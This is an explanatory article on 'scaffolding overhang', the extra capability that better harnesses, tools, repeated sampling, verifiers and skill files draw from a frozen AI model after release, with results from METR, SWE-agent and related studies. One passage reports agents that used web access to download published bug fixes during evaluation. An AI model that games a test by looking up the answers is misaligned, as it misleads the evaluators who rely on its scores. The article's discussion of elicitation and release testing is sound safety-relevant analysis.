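# Scaffolding overhang: how AI models gain capability after release

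## Harnesses, released models and unused ability

Scaffolding overhang is the gap between what an AI model does with the software available at its release and what the same model could do with better software. The term applies mainly to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions. An agent combines a model, which stops changing once its developer finishes training it, with ordinary software called a harness or scaffold, which the developer and outsiders can keep improving for years. If those improvements are large, tests at release understate what the model will later do, which matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress or decides whether a model is safe to release.

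### The model and the software around it

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts until the output becomes useful. Using the model does not change its weights. In a comparison between two test results, the model is *frozen* if it had the same weights in both tests.

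On its own, a model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no record of earlier work. The harness supplies these abilities. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent, and adds that any test of an agent tests the harness and model together. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, list what a harness may contain: tools such as a command line or a search engine, rules for what the model sees and what goes into memory, standing instructions, written guides to particular kinds of work, calls to other models, procedures for choosing among several answers, and steps where the model criticises its own output.

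Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. But most writers treat the words as synonyms, and "harness" covers both here. An *evaluation* harness is separate software that hands out test tasks and grades the results.

### One turn of an agent loop

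*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small example to explain the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns a short text in a fixed format requesting the command that prints the README. The harness runs that command on the user's computer, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. With the README in the prompt, the model can request the next action, perhaps an edit to the file. The cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of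 a tool request. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to that final reply as one turn, and a turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex resends the history each time and the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Without changing the model's weights, a programmer can change what that version preserves, which tools the prompt lists or how the loop handles an error. Any of these choices may determine whether the agent finishes the job.

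### What can change after release

An AI product can improve after release for four reasons, and a single headline figure can combine the effects of all four. "Inference" in the table means running a model rather than training it, and fine-tuning is a short round of further training.

| What changes | Example | Who can change it | Weights | Scaffolding overhang? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | A step that runs the tests before the agent submits its code | Anyone with access to the model | Same | Yes |
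| The inference budget | Eight attempts in place of one | Anyone who can pay for it | Same | Yes, if the comparison states the spending |
| The developer's version of the model | A retrained model under the old product name | The developer | Different | No |
| The model, through fine-tuning by others | Further training on examples of one kind of task | Anyone who holds the weights, or customers to whom the developer offers fine-tuning | Different | No |

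The effect of the inference budget is hard to separate from that of the harness, because a larger budget often doesn't help until a harness uses it, for example by generating several answers and picking the best. But finding a harness that scores higher only because it uses ten times the budget is different from finding one that scores higher on the same budget.

Let *S*(*W*, *H*, *B*) be the score on a fixed set of tasks of a model with weights *W*, in harness *H*, with inference budget *B*. If *H*₀ and *B*₀ are the best harness and the usual budget at release, the overhang at a budget *B* is *S*(*W*, *H*\*, *B*) − *S*(*W*, *H*₀, *B*₀), where *H*\* is the best harness that anyone could build. Researchers cannot observe *H*\*, but they can get a lower bound on the overhang by finding a later harness that beats *H*₀. They cannot infer an upper bound from failing to find one.

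The definition requires *W* to stay the same partly because a developer that retrains a model can test the new version and, if need be, hold it back. The developer has no such natural point for testing when an outsider publishes a better harness for a model already in use. The same is true when outsiders fine-tune a model, and anyone judging how dangerous a model could become has to consider that too. The definition excludes fine-tuning because further training can add knowledge that the model lacked, whereas an overhang consists of ability that was already there.

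*SIA* (2026), a paper on a system that revises both its harness and its weights, gives some idea of that difference. On a task that required fast code for a particular Nvidia chip, the retrained model produced designs suited to the chip that the original model had not produced under any harness in the study. On a legal task, retraining made the model better at distinguishing among 191 criminal charges without any hint in the prompt. The paper's biology example is less convincing, because the retrained model learned to round estimated counts to non-negative whole numbers, which a programmer could have made the harness do with one line of code.

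Whether the weights set a firm ceiling is therefore an open question. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that they do, and that work on the harness is a search beneath that ceiling. The paper acknowledges that its data do not settle the question, and that doing so would require an experiment that varies the harness while the weights stay fixed. It also describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data, so that text the model generates changes its weights. A gain from such a system does not come from a frozen model, even if it started with the harness.

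An experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how much the measured overhang can depend on which gains are counted. METR ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each task. In a simple harness, the raw model from before OpenAI's later training solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then kept that version and improved the harness with a better message format, more tools and a step that generated eight possible actions and chose the best. The score rose to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Only 8 points of the total 33-point rise could therefore count as scaffolding overhang. Even those 8 may partly reflect extra training, because the model that chose among the eight actions was a copy that METR had fine-tuned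 on 8,947 human ratings.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Testers call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do "elicitation". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, including prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, selection from several candidate answers, an agent harness, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Elicitation can also include fine-tuning. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) asks for at least basic fine-tuning because others may fine-tune a model whose weights are public or stolen, and even users without the weights will try many prompts and tools.

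The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. It overlaps with scaffolding overhang, which concerns harnesses that did not exist when the model was released. A tester who uses a poor harness when better ones are freely available leaves an elicitation gap that existing methods could close. Comparing a careless early score with a careful later one makes this kind of gap look like overhang.

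METR's guidelines also help identify which failures a harness can repair. METR calls some failures spurious, such as when the agent's code mistakenly cuts off the task instructions, or when the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. A bug fix or a reminder in the prompt corrects these on nearly any task. It calls others real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and testers cannot know in advance whether more effort will help with these. The cause may be the model or the lack of a tool that would take a lot of work to build. METR presented these categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

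### Where the idea came from

*The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 forum post written soon after the release of GPT-4, noted that the model outperformed people on many short mental tasks but was poor at carrying out long plans. The post called this mismatch an overhang, warning that anything that supplied the missing planning ability would immediately have a powerful model to work with. Programmers were already trying to supply it with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early harnesses that had GPT-4 write its own prompts, store notes and judge its last step. The post took the results as a sign of latent planning ability that software could draw out.

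The post made several points that still shape discussion of the subject. Builders were designing harnesses to work with any model, so a better model could replace the one in an existing harness. Building a harness takes little computing power. A developer that tested its next model without a harness could not be sure it was safe, because the same model might show dangerous abilities inside a good one. A model that wrote good code might also improve its own harness, though the post predicted little gain from this while models programmed so much worse than people. As a remedy, it proposed pausing large training runs.

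The post expressed uncertainty about how far harnesses could improve GPT-4. AutoGPT turned out to be a weak example, because in METR's experiment an August 2023 version did noticeably worse than METR's simple harness around the same model. The post's concept of overhang is also broader than scaffolding overhang, since new training methods could close it just as well as new software could.

A year later, in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner named the wider category "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps that keep a model from using the abilities it has. He includes harnesses, tools and longer context windows, as well as training on human feedback, which changes the weights. He counts the whole rise in METR's experiment, from 5% to nearly 40%, as unhobbling. That is reasonable for forecasting what AI companies will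 be able to build, but it is of little use for predicting what will happen to a model that has already been released.

"Capability overhang" has also acquired a commercial meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, found the concept kept coming up at that year's Davos meeting. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures how people use its products. It reports that a heavy Plus user draws on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median subscriber, and that 19% of active paying users in companies have never tried the data analysis feature. These people could close the gap with the product they already have. The report acknowledges that its measure does not capture the ceiling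 of what the tools can do. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that such talk lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit. That dispute has no bearing on what a frozen model could do in a harness that nobody has written yet.

### Two claims to test

The case for taking scaffolding overhang seriously rests partly on the claim that models have a large amount of unused ability. Zhang, in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, calls existing models "severely underutilized". Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe more modestly in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have in numerous cases drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

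One natural way to judge the overhang's size is to compare it with the improvement that the next model brings. A commenter under the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubts that better harnesses could beat that improvement on a standard coding test. Some recent results support this doubt. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness altered the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but the share of tasks solved by no more than 8 percentage points. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports big gains for a small model and less room for improvement as the model gets stronger. Developers also now train models inside harnesses, a practice that *The Agency Overhang* predicted and warned about. This training may use up part of the overhang before release.

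The other claim is that anyone can unlock a model's unused ability. It has some support, because the code of the Codex harness is public and, as Bolin notes, users can connect it to any model server that follows the same interface. However, AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, in computing power, and in the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. Gundlach and colleagues also speculate that a developer can tune its model and harness to each other, and that outsiders who cannot retrain the model may never match the result. The average user's skill hardly matters if one skilled programmer can publish a harness that works for everybody. But if each task needs its own harness, built by someone who knows the field, a widely available model could have a large overhang that most people cannot use.

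## How a harness raises the score of an unchanged model

How much more outsiders can get from a released model depends on how harnesses raise its score. Besides the parts already described, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists a verifier and code that retries failed steps. The table below groups the parts by how they affect the score. "Verifier" here means anything that judges an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model.

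| Part | What goes in | How it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and file interface | The model's requests | Turns them into searches, edits and program runs | Awkward commands, or too much output |
| Context selection and memory | The history of the job and saved notes | Keeps what the next step needs in the prompt | Drops a fact that the agent cannot get back |
| Feedback from running code | Error messages and test results | Exposes a mistake before later steps build on it | The check misses the mistake, or the model repeats it |
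| Repeated sampling with selection | Several attempts at one task | Gives the model more chances to be right | The verifier picks a wrong attempt |
| Division of work | Subtasks for separate model calls | Covers several lines of search at once | Handovers use up the budget and pass on errors |
| Instructions and skill files | Guidance from an author | Supplies a procedure the model would not have followed | The guidance is wrong, or the model never opens it |

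### Tool and file interfaces

A plain Linux shell suits a language model badly. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) observed that the shell has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file, gives no warning after a bad edit, and can answer a search with pages of irrelevant lines that fill up the prompt. The paper introduced a replacement whose search commands return at most 50 results, or a message to narrow the query if there are more. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, and a linter (a program that looks for errors such as broken syntax) rejects edits that would damage the file.

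On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) solved 18.0% of tasks with SWE-agent's purpose-built interface and 7.3% with a plain shell. Both agents had a limit of $4 per task. The 10.7-point gap slightly overstates the interface's benefit, because SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example and the shell agent's did not. With an example, the shell agent solved 11.0%, which narrows the gap to 7 points. When neither prompt includes an example, the gap is 9 points.

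Yang and colleagues also changed parts of the interface one at a time, an experiment known as an ablation.

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Prompt keeps all past output, not just the last five results | 15.0% |
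| No worked example | 16.3% |

The agent did worse with a badly designed search tool than with no search tool. When the tool showed results one at a time, the agent tended to page through all of them, which could use up its budget or its context window.

Removing the edit command, the search commands, the short viewing window, the trimmed history and the worked example one at a time produces drops that sum to 20 points, almost twice the interface's whole lead over the shell, so the parts evidently overlap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an ablation result holds only for the configuration in which it was measured. The smaller drops may also be partly noise, since 3 points here means nine tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores of ten reruns of one unchanged agent, on a related set of 500 tasks, differed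 by up to 6 points.

Stronger models need less help of this kind. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's loop fixed and varied the parts around it for four models. Ready-made file tools improved the results of models that were weak at shell commands, but models skilled with the shell did as well using it alone, at much lower cost.

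### Context selection and memory

When a job outgrows the context window, the harness has to leave something out. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when this matters, using an agent that saw a fact early on and needed it much later to choose among ten options. One harness kept the full history, and another kept only the latest 24,000 tokens.

With the full history, a small OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. With the shortened history, it also chose correctly in all 200 when it could look the fact up again, which it did. When it could not, it chose correctly in 7.5% of episodes, about what guessing would give. Adding one sentence to the prompt, inviting the model to repeat any information to carry forward, raised that to 28.5%. The model itself was unchanged, and it used the fact whenever its notes contained it. Dropping old text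 also made each episode about three to four times as expensive, because the provider charges much less for a prompt whose beginning it has already processed.

This helps explain why elaborate memory systems often add little to coding agents, which can usually read a file again. Fan and colleagues found that trimming the history helped mainly by keeping the agent from overrunning its context window and crashing, so the benefit shrank as the window grew. A tool for recalling deleted output added no accuracy, and the models rarely used it. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) suggests this may happen because agents can't see what they have stored. Without such a display, agents that could store and retrieve text stored too much and retrieved too little. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) removed memory and context management together from finished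 harnesses and found effects too small to distinguish from zero, but removing the controller, the code that sequences experiments and tracks their state, generally lowered scores.

Memory matters more when an agent has to work out the rules for itself, as in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its two official harnesses give very different scores. Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games and found a 63-point gap between them. The weaker harness deleted old turns, and replacing them with a summary instead closed 86% of the gap, though that figure is rough because he had only one run per game.

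### Feedback and recovery from errors

Small error rates at each step make long jobs likely to fail. If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 95% success rate per step, a 20-step job succeeds only 36% of the time.

Suppose the harness catches a share *c* of the errors, perhaps by running the code, and lets the model retry the step once with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

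*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*.

If the harness catches half of the errors and the model retries each of those steps once, the success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 97.4%, and the 20-step job succeeds about 59% of the time. If the harness catches all of the errors, the job succeeds 95% of the time. The relative benefit grows with the length of the job. Over 100 steps, catching half of the errors raises the job's success rate from 0.6% to 7%.

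Real retries succeed less often than those in the example above, because whatever caused the first error often causes the next. In SWE-agent's runs, an attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. If retries in the example succeeded 57% of the time instead of 95%, the job's success rate would fall from 59% to 48%.

Errors also cluster on hard tasks. If steps succeed 99% of the time on half of the tasks and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but jobs succeed 48% of the time without error-catching and 63% with it. The harness then adds 15 points instead of the 23 predicted by the simple formula.

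Feedback from running code is one of the more dependable parts of a harness. Gundlach and colleagues found that on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific work, a harness built around self-debugging made models both more accurate and cheaper to run. On other benchmarks, changing the harness often helped some models and hurt others. The feedback has to come from outside the model, though. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models sometimes did worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning without such feedback.

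### Repeated attempts and the verifier

A model's output varies between attempts, so a harness can run the model many times and submit one of the answers. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then *N* attempts contain at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which researchers call the coverage. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts have a coverage of 88%.

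The harness still has to choose. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the harness submits one of the accepted answers at random. The chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt is *s* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*). A formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives then gives the probability of submitting a right answer:

(*p* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

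With the same 20 attempts, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers yields a right answer only about 52% of the time, compared with about 83% for a verifier that accepts 1% of them.

Out of 100 attempts, about 10 are right and 90 are wrong. A verifier that accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones lets through 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so about 53% of the answers it accepts are right. This ratio, *p*/*s*, limits the success rate however many attempts the model makes, and only a better verifier would raise it. With 20 attempts, the success rate is already within a percentage point of that limit.

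*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) shows that a harness can raise a model's score by running it many times, provided the harness can identify a correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct ran in an open-source harness called Moatless Tools. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt per task to 56% with 250. Tests written for each project identified the successes, but a programmer facing a new bug may not have such tests. MATH, a set of word problems, has none. There, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the harness had to pick one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

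The gains from a harness should therefore be largest on tasks where it can check answers easily and reliably, which it can't do for an essay or a business plan. Such tasks include writing code that has good tests, writing formal proofs, where a proof checker accepts nothing false, and solving puzzles for which a program can be tried on worked examples.

Correlated failures also reduce the gain from repeated sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would have a coverage of 96%. The coverage Iyengar computes from the measured success rates is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding another model helps less than it would if failures were independent, since models tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair, the gain was 1.6 points instead of the 5 that independent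 failures would have produced.

Verifiers also tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges on a larger set of MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Going from one judge to a majority vote over nine calls made almost no difference on those problems, though it added as much as 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A verifier can also lower the score by rejecting right answers. When a coding agent had only one attempt per task, filtering its work through a judge cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had nothing else to submit when the judge rejected a correct solution.

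More attempts do not always let a weak model match a strong one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the ordinary tests for short programming problems and ran them against a much larger hidden set of tests. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if the attempts were free.

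Iyengar's results appear to show the opposite. The ordinary tests wrongly passed 31% of GPT-4o's incorrect programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The two findings can both hold, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, but it makes so few that most of the programs that pass are still correct. A verifier's error rate depends on the model, so anyone who puts a better model into an existing harness should measure that rate again.

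### Several model calls, and written guidance

Some harnesses split a task among several model calls, each with its own instructions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared such arrangements with a single agent using the same amount of computation. Agents that worked in parallel without a central coordinator did 9.2% better on web navigation, which requires searching many places. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse. Coordination used up tokens that the agents needed for the task, and mistakes spread from one agent to another unless some step checked them.

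Written guidance is very easy to add, and its measured effects are large. A skill file is a written guide that the model opens when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three current combinations of harness and model with and without skill files curated by people. The files raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the agents had to write their own files first, all three combinations scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent confidently wrote incorrect guidance.

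Automatically revised skill files seem to work better than single drafts. On the same benchmark, *Skill^∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 45.5% without skill files, 56.4% with files curated by people and 60.7% with files that software had repeatedly improved. *Harness^2* (2026) automatically improved a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising the model's average score on office, web and coding tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Much of that gain came from skill files. The score fell to 75.5 when they were removed, and to 79.3 when the prompt changes were removed instead.

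A standing instruction to make a plan is another form of guidance. Fan and colleagues found that the instruction kept weaker models working long enough to attempt an edit, which raised their success rate. Stronger models succeeded about as often without it, and with it they mostly saved money by doing less redundant checking.

### What a harness cannot supply

Sampling and selection can only find answers that the model sometimes produces. Brown and colleagues gave small models 10,000 attempts at each of several competitive programming problems. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none. Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted agent systems had solved.

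Better tools don't fix faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort SWE-agent's failures by cause. Fixes that were wrong or too narrow accounted for 52%, while repeated failed edits, which a better editor might prevent, accounted for only 23.4%. Yang and colleagues also doubted that a bigger budget would help much, because 93% of the successful runs had finished before the money ran out.

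A harness can give a model facts through a search tool or a skill file, but it cannot guarantee that the model will use them well. Rodionov let agents play seven tutorial mazes before a harder one. The practice lowered the scores of agents running on GPT-5.5. It helped agents running on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning-effort setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

### Was the ability in the model?

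When a new harness raises a score, the gain may come from an ability the model already had, or from the harness author's understanding of the task, which is written into the software. At one extreme, ARC-AGI-3's organisers published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, so its score is no evidence of a model's ability. At the other extreme, SWE-agent's editor contains no knowledge of any particular bug, so the ability to fix the bugs must come mostly from GPT-4 Turbo.

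Most harnesses do some mix of removing general obstacles and supplying knowledge of a particular task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the ability to act belongs to the combination of model and harness, not to the model alone. That describes agents fairly but doesn't help predict what a released model will do next. A more useful test is to freeze the harness and compare it with a plain loop, using the same model and budget, on kinds of task the harness's author did not have in mind. If the harness still helps, it has probably removed a general obstacle, and a single software release could improve the model's performance on many tasks. If the gain disappears, it came from knowledge of the original task, and extending the harness to each new field will take an expert in that field.

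Researchers running this test need to make sure that the agent can't use its tools to look up the answers. Liu and Han initially gave their agents web access and found that in 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had downloaded the published fix for the bug. They discarded those runs and cut off network access.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a version of this test. The benchmark's organisers hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the example suggests that such harnesses transfer to some unseen games but not others, although the paper concludes that they do not transfer. The 97.1% score also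 shows that the model could already read that game and enter moves, but had lacked a workable strategy.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models write and revise their own software for ARC-AGI-3, and scores rose more on the games they practised on than on new ones. Choosing the version with the best practice score still raised scores on new games by about 4.5 points. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), which used an older set of puzzles, no harness measurably helped on held-out tasks, even though those tasks shared their building blocks with the practice ones. A Qwen model that had not been trained in one of the harnesses solved only 18 of 100 tasks with it, compared with 31 in a plain loop.

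Rodionov's experiment comes closest to the full test, because he ran the same agent on three very different kinds of task. He changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. On ARC-AGI-3, this raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but had small, mixed effects on command-line work. The agent also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the instruction.

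A harness built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general one. To find out why, Rodionov had a script automatically apply one rule that was already in the general agent's instructions, about when to restart a game. This closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, so much of the specialised harness's advantage came from making sure the agent acted on information it already had.

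## Units for the size of a gain: points, cost and equivalent training compute

Most of the experiments described so far measure a harness's benefit in percentage points. Comparing a harness with a new model or a larger training budget requires converting those points into another unit, and the conversion can make the same result look trivial or enormous.

### Percentage points and log-odds

A gain in percentage points is the difference between two scores on the same tasks. It is easy to check, but its meaning depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of an agent's failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Percentage points also don't measure how hard the newly solved tasks were or how much it cost to run the agent on them.

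Measuring a gain in log-odds adjusts for how high the score already was. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects published coding scores in which GPT-4o solved 23.2% of tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in the Agentless harness, a gain of 15.6 points. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.63, a factor of 2.1, which is a gain of 0.74 in log-odds. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would add only 5 points for an agent that already solves 90% of its tasks.

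Log-odds become unreliable near the ends of the scale. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, an agent that goes from one solved task to two has doubled its odds. At the other end, a benchmark may contain faulty tasks that no agent can pass. The real maximum is then below 100%, and log-odds understate the gains of an agent close to it.

### Cost at equal accuracy

Some harnesses save money without solving more tasks, a gain that points can miss. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), for instance, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with no significant difference in accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records both the accuracy and the cost of each agent run and identifies the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beats on both measures. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks, so high cost is a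 poor indicator of high accuracy.

The result depends on what counts as cost. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on three of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured cost in tokens, but on only one when they measured it in dollars. A price cut could change the dollar result without any change to the agent. Neither measure includes the time of the person supervising the agent. Vats and Golev point out that this person has to wait through the agent's idle steps and check that those steps did no damage. Cost per solved task is also flawed because an agent can lower it by giving up quickly on hard tasks. If the weaker harness cannot match the stronger one's accuracy at any price, their costs cannot be compared at equal accuracy.

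### Months of model progress

A gain can also be measured by how long model developers would take to deliver the same improvement. In the survey's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 52.8% in a small harness called mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 76.8% in the same harness. That is 24 points in nine months, or about 2.7 points a month. At that rate, a harness that adds 7 points equals about two and a half months of progress.

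This figure helps users decide whether to build a better harness or wait for a better model, but it assumes steady progress between two releases. Scores usually rise more slowly as they approach the maximum, so the same 7 points then equal more months of progress. Part of the 24-point rise also reflects a move from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line to its more expensive Opus line, which has little to do with the passage of time.

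### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit that would allow comparisons across benchmarks. They surveyed what they called post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of its training. They sorted these into five types:

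- tools, such as teaching a model to use a web browser
- prompting, such as including solved examples
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice, meaning ways to generate several answers and pick one
- data, meaning ways to produce better material for fine-tuning

The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p*, and the enhancement raises its score to *p*\*. If a model in the same family would need training compute *C*′ to reach *p*\* without the enhancement, the gain is *C*′/*C*. The definition assumes that developers train every model in the family as efficiently as possible.

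The researchers took their data from published papers and ran no experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (weights) wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one that a trained verifier rated highest. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter version, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold. Where the papers contained no suitable pair, the researchers sometimes fitted a line relating score to the logarithm of compute and estimated the gain from it.

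The table gives some of their estimates. One-time cost is the compute spent on fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
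| Chain of thought: asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | 80 times |
| Verification: the maths verifier described above | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| AlphaCode's sample selection for programming | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2 times |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science and technology; over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
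| InstructGPT: training on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, published a summary under the same title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Its headline claim is that some enhancements match 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost, though the page later gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times. The 1% covers only the compute for fine-tuning. It excludes running costs and labour, and the labour can be substantial. One improved verifier needed almost no extra compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

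The headline also provides little evidence about frozen models. Of the 14 entries with an estimated gain in the paper's summary table, only few-shot prompting, chain of thought and LATS required no fine-tuning. All three made each answer at least five times as expensive. The study therefore contains no clean example of a harness that improved an unchanged model without raising the cost per answer.

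Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for most agent harnesses. A bare model cannot attempt most agent tasks, no matter how much compute was used to train it, so no value of *C*′ exists. They suggested comparing one harness with another, but found few results that would allow this.

They also listed reasons to doubt the estimates they did make. Researchers who propose a method tend to test it on benchmarks where it does well. When a benchmark offered several suitable pairs of models, they normally used the pair with the highest gain. Some of the larger models had been trained on too little text for their size, which made them easier for a smaller model to match.

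To correct that last problem, the researchers re-estimated the benefit of chain of thought using models that had probably had more suitable training. On seven of eight benchmarks the gain was between 1.2 and 2, far below the original estimate of 9, although the new tasks also involved less maths. The researchers argue that uncertain estimates can still be informative when taken together. Combining estimates reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that many of them share.

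### A worked conversion

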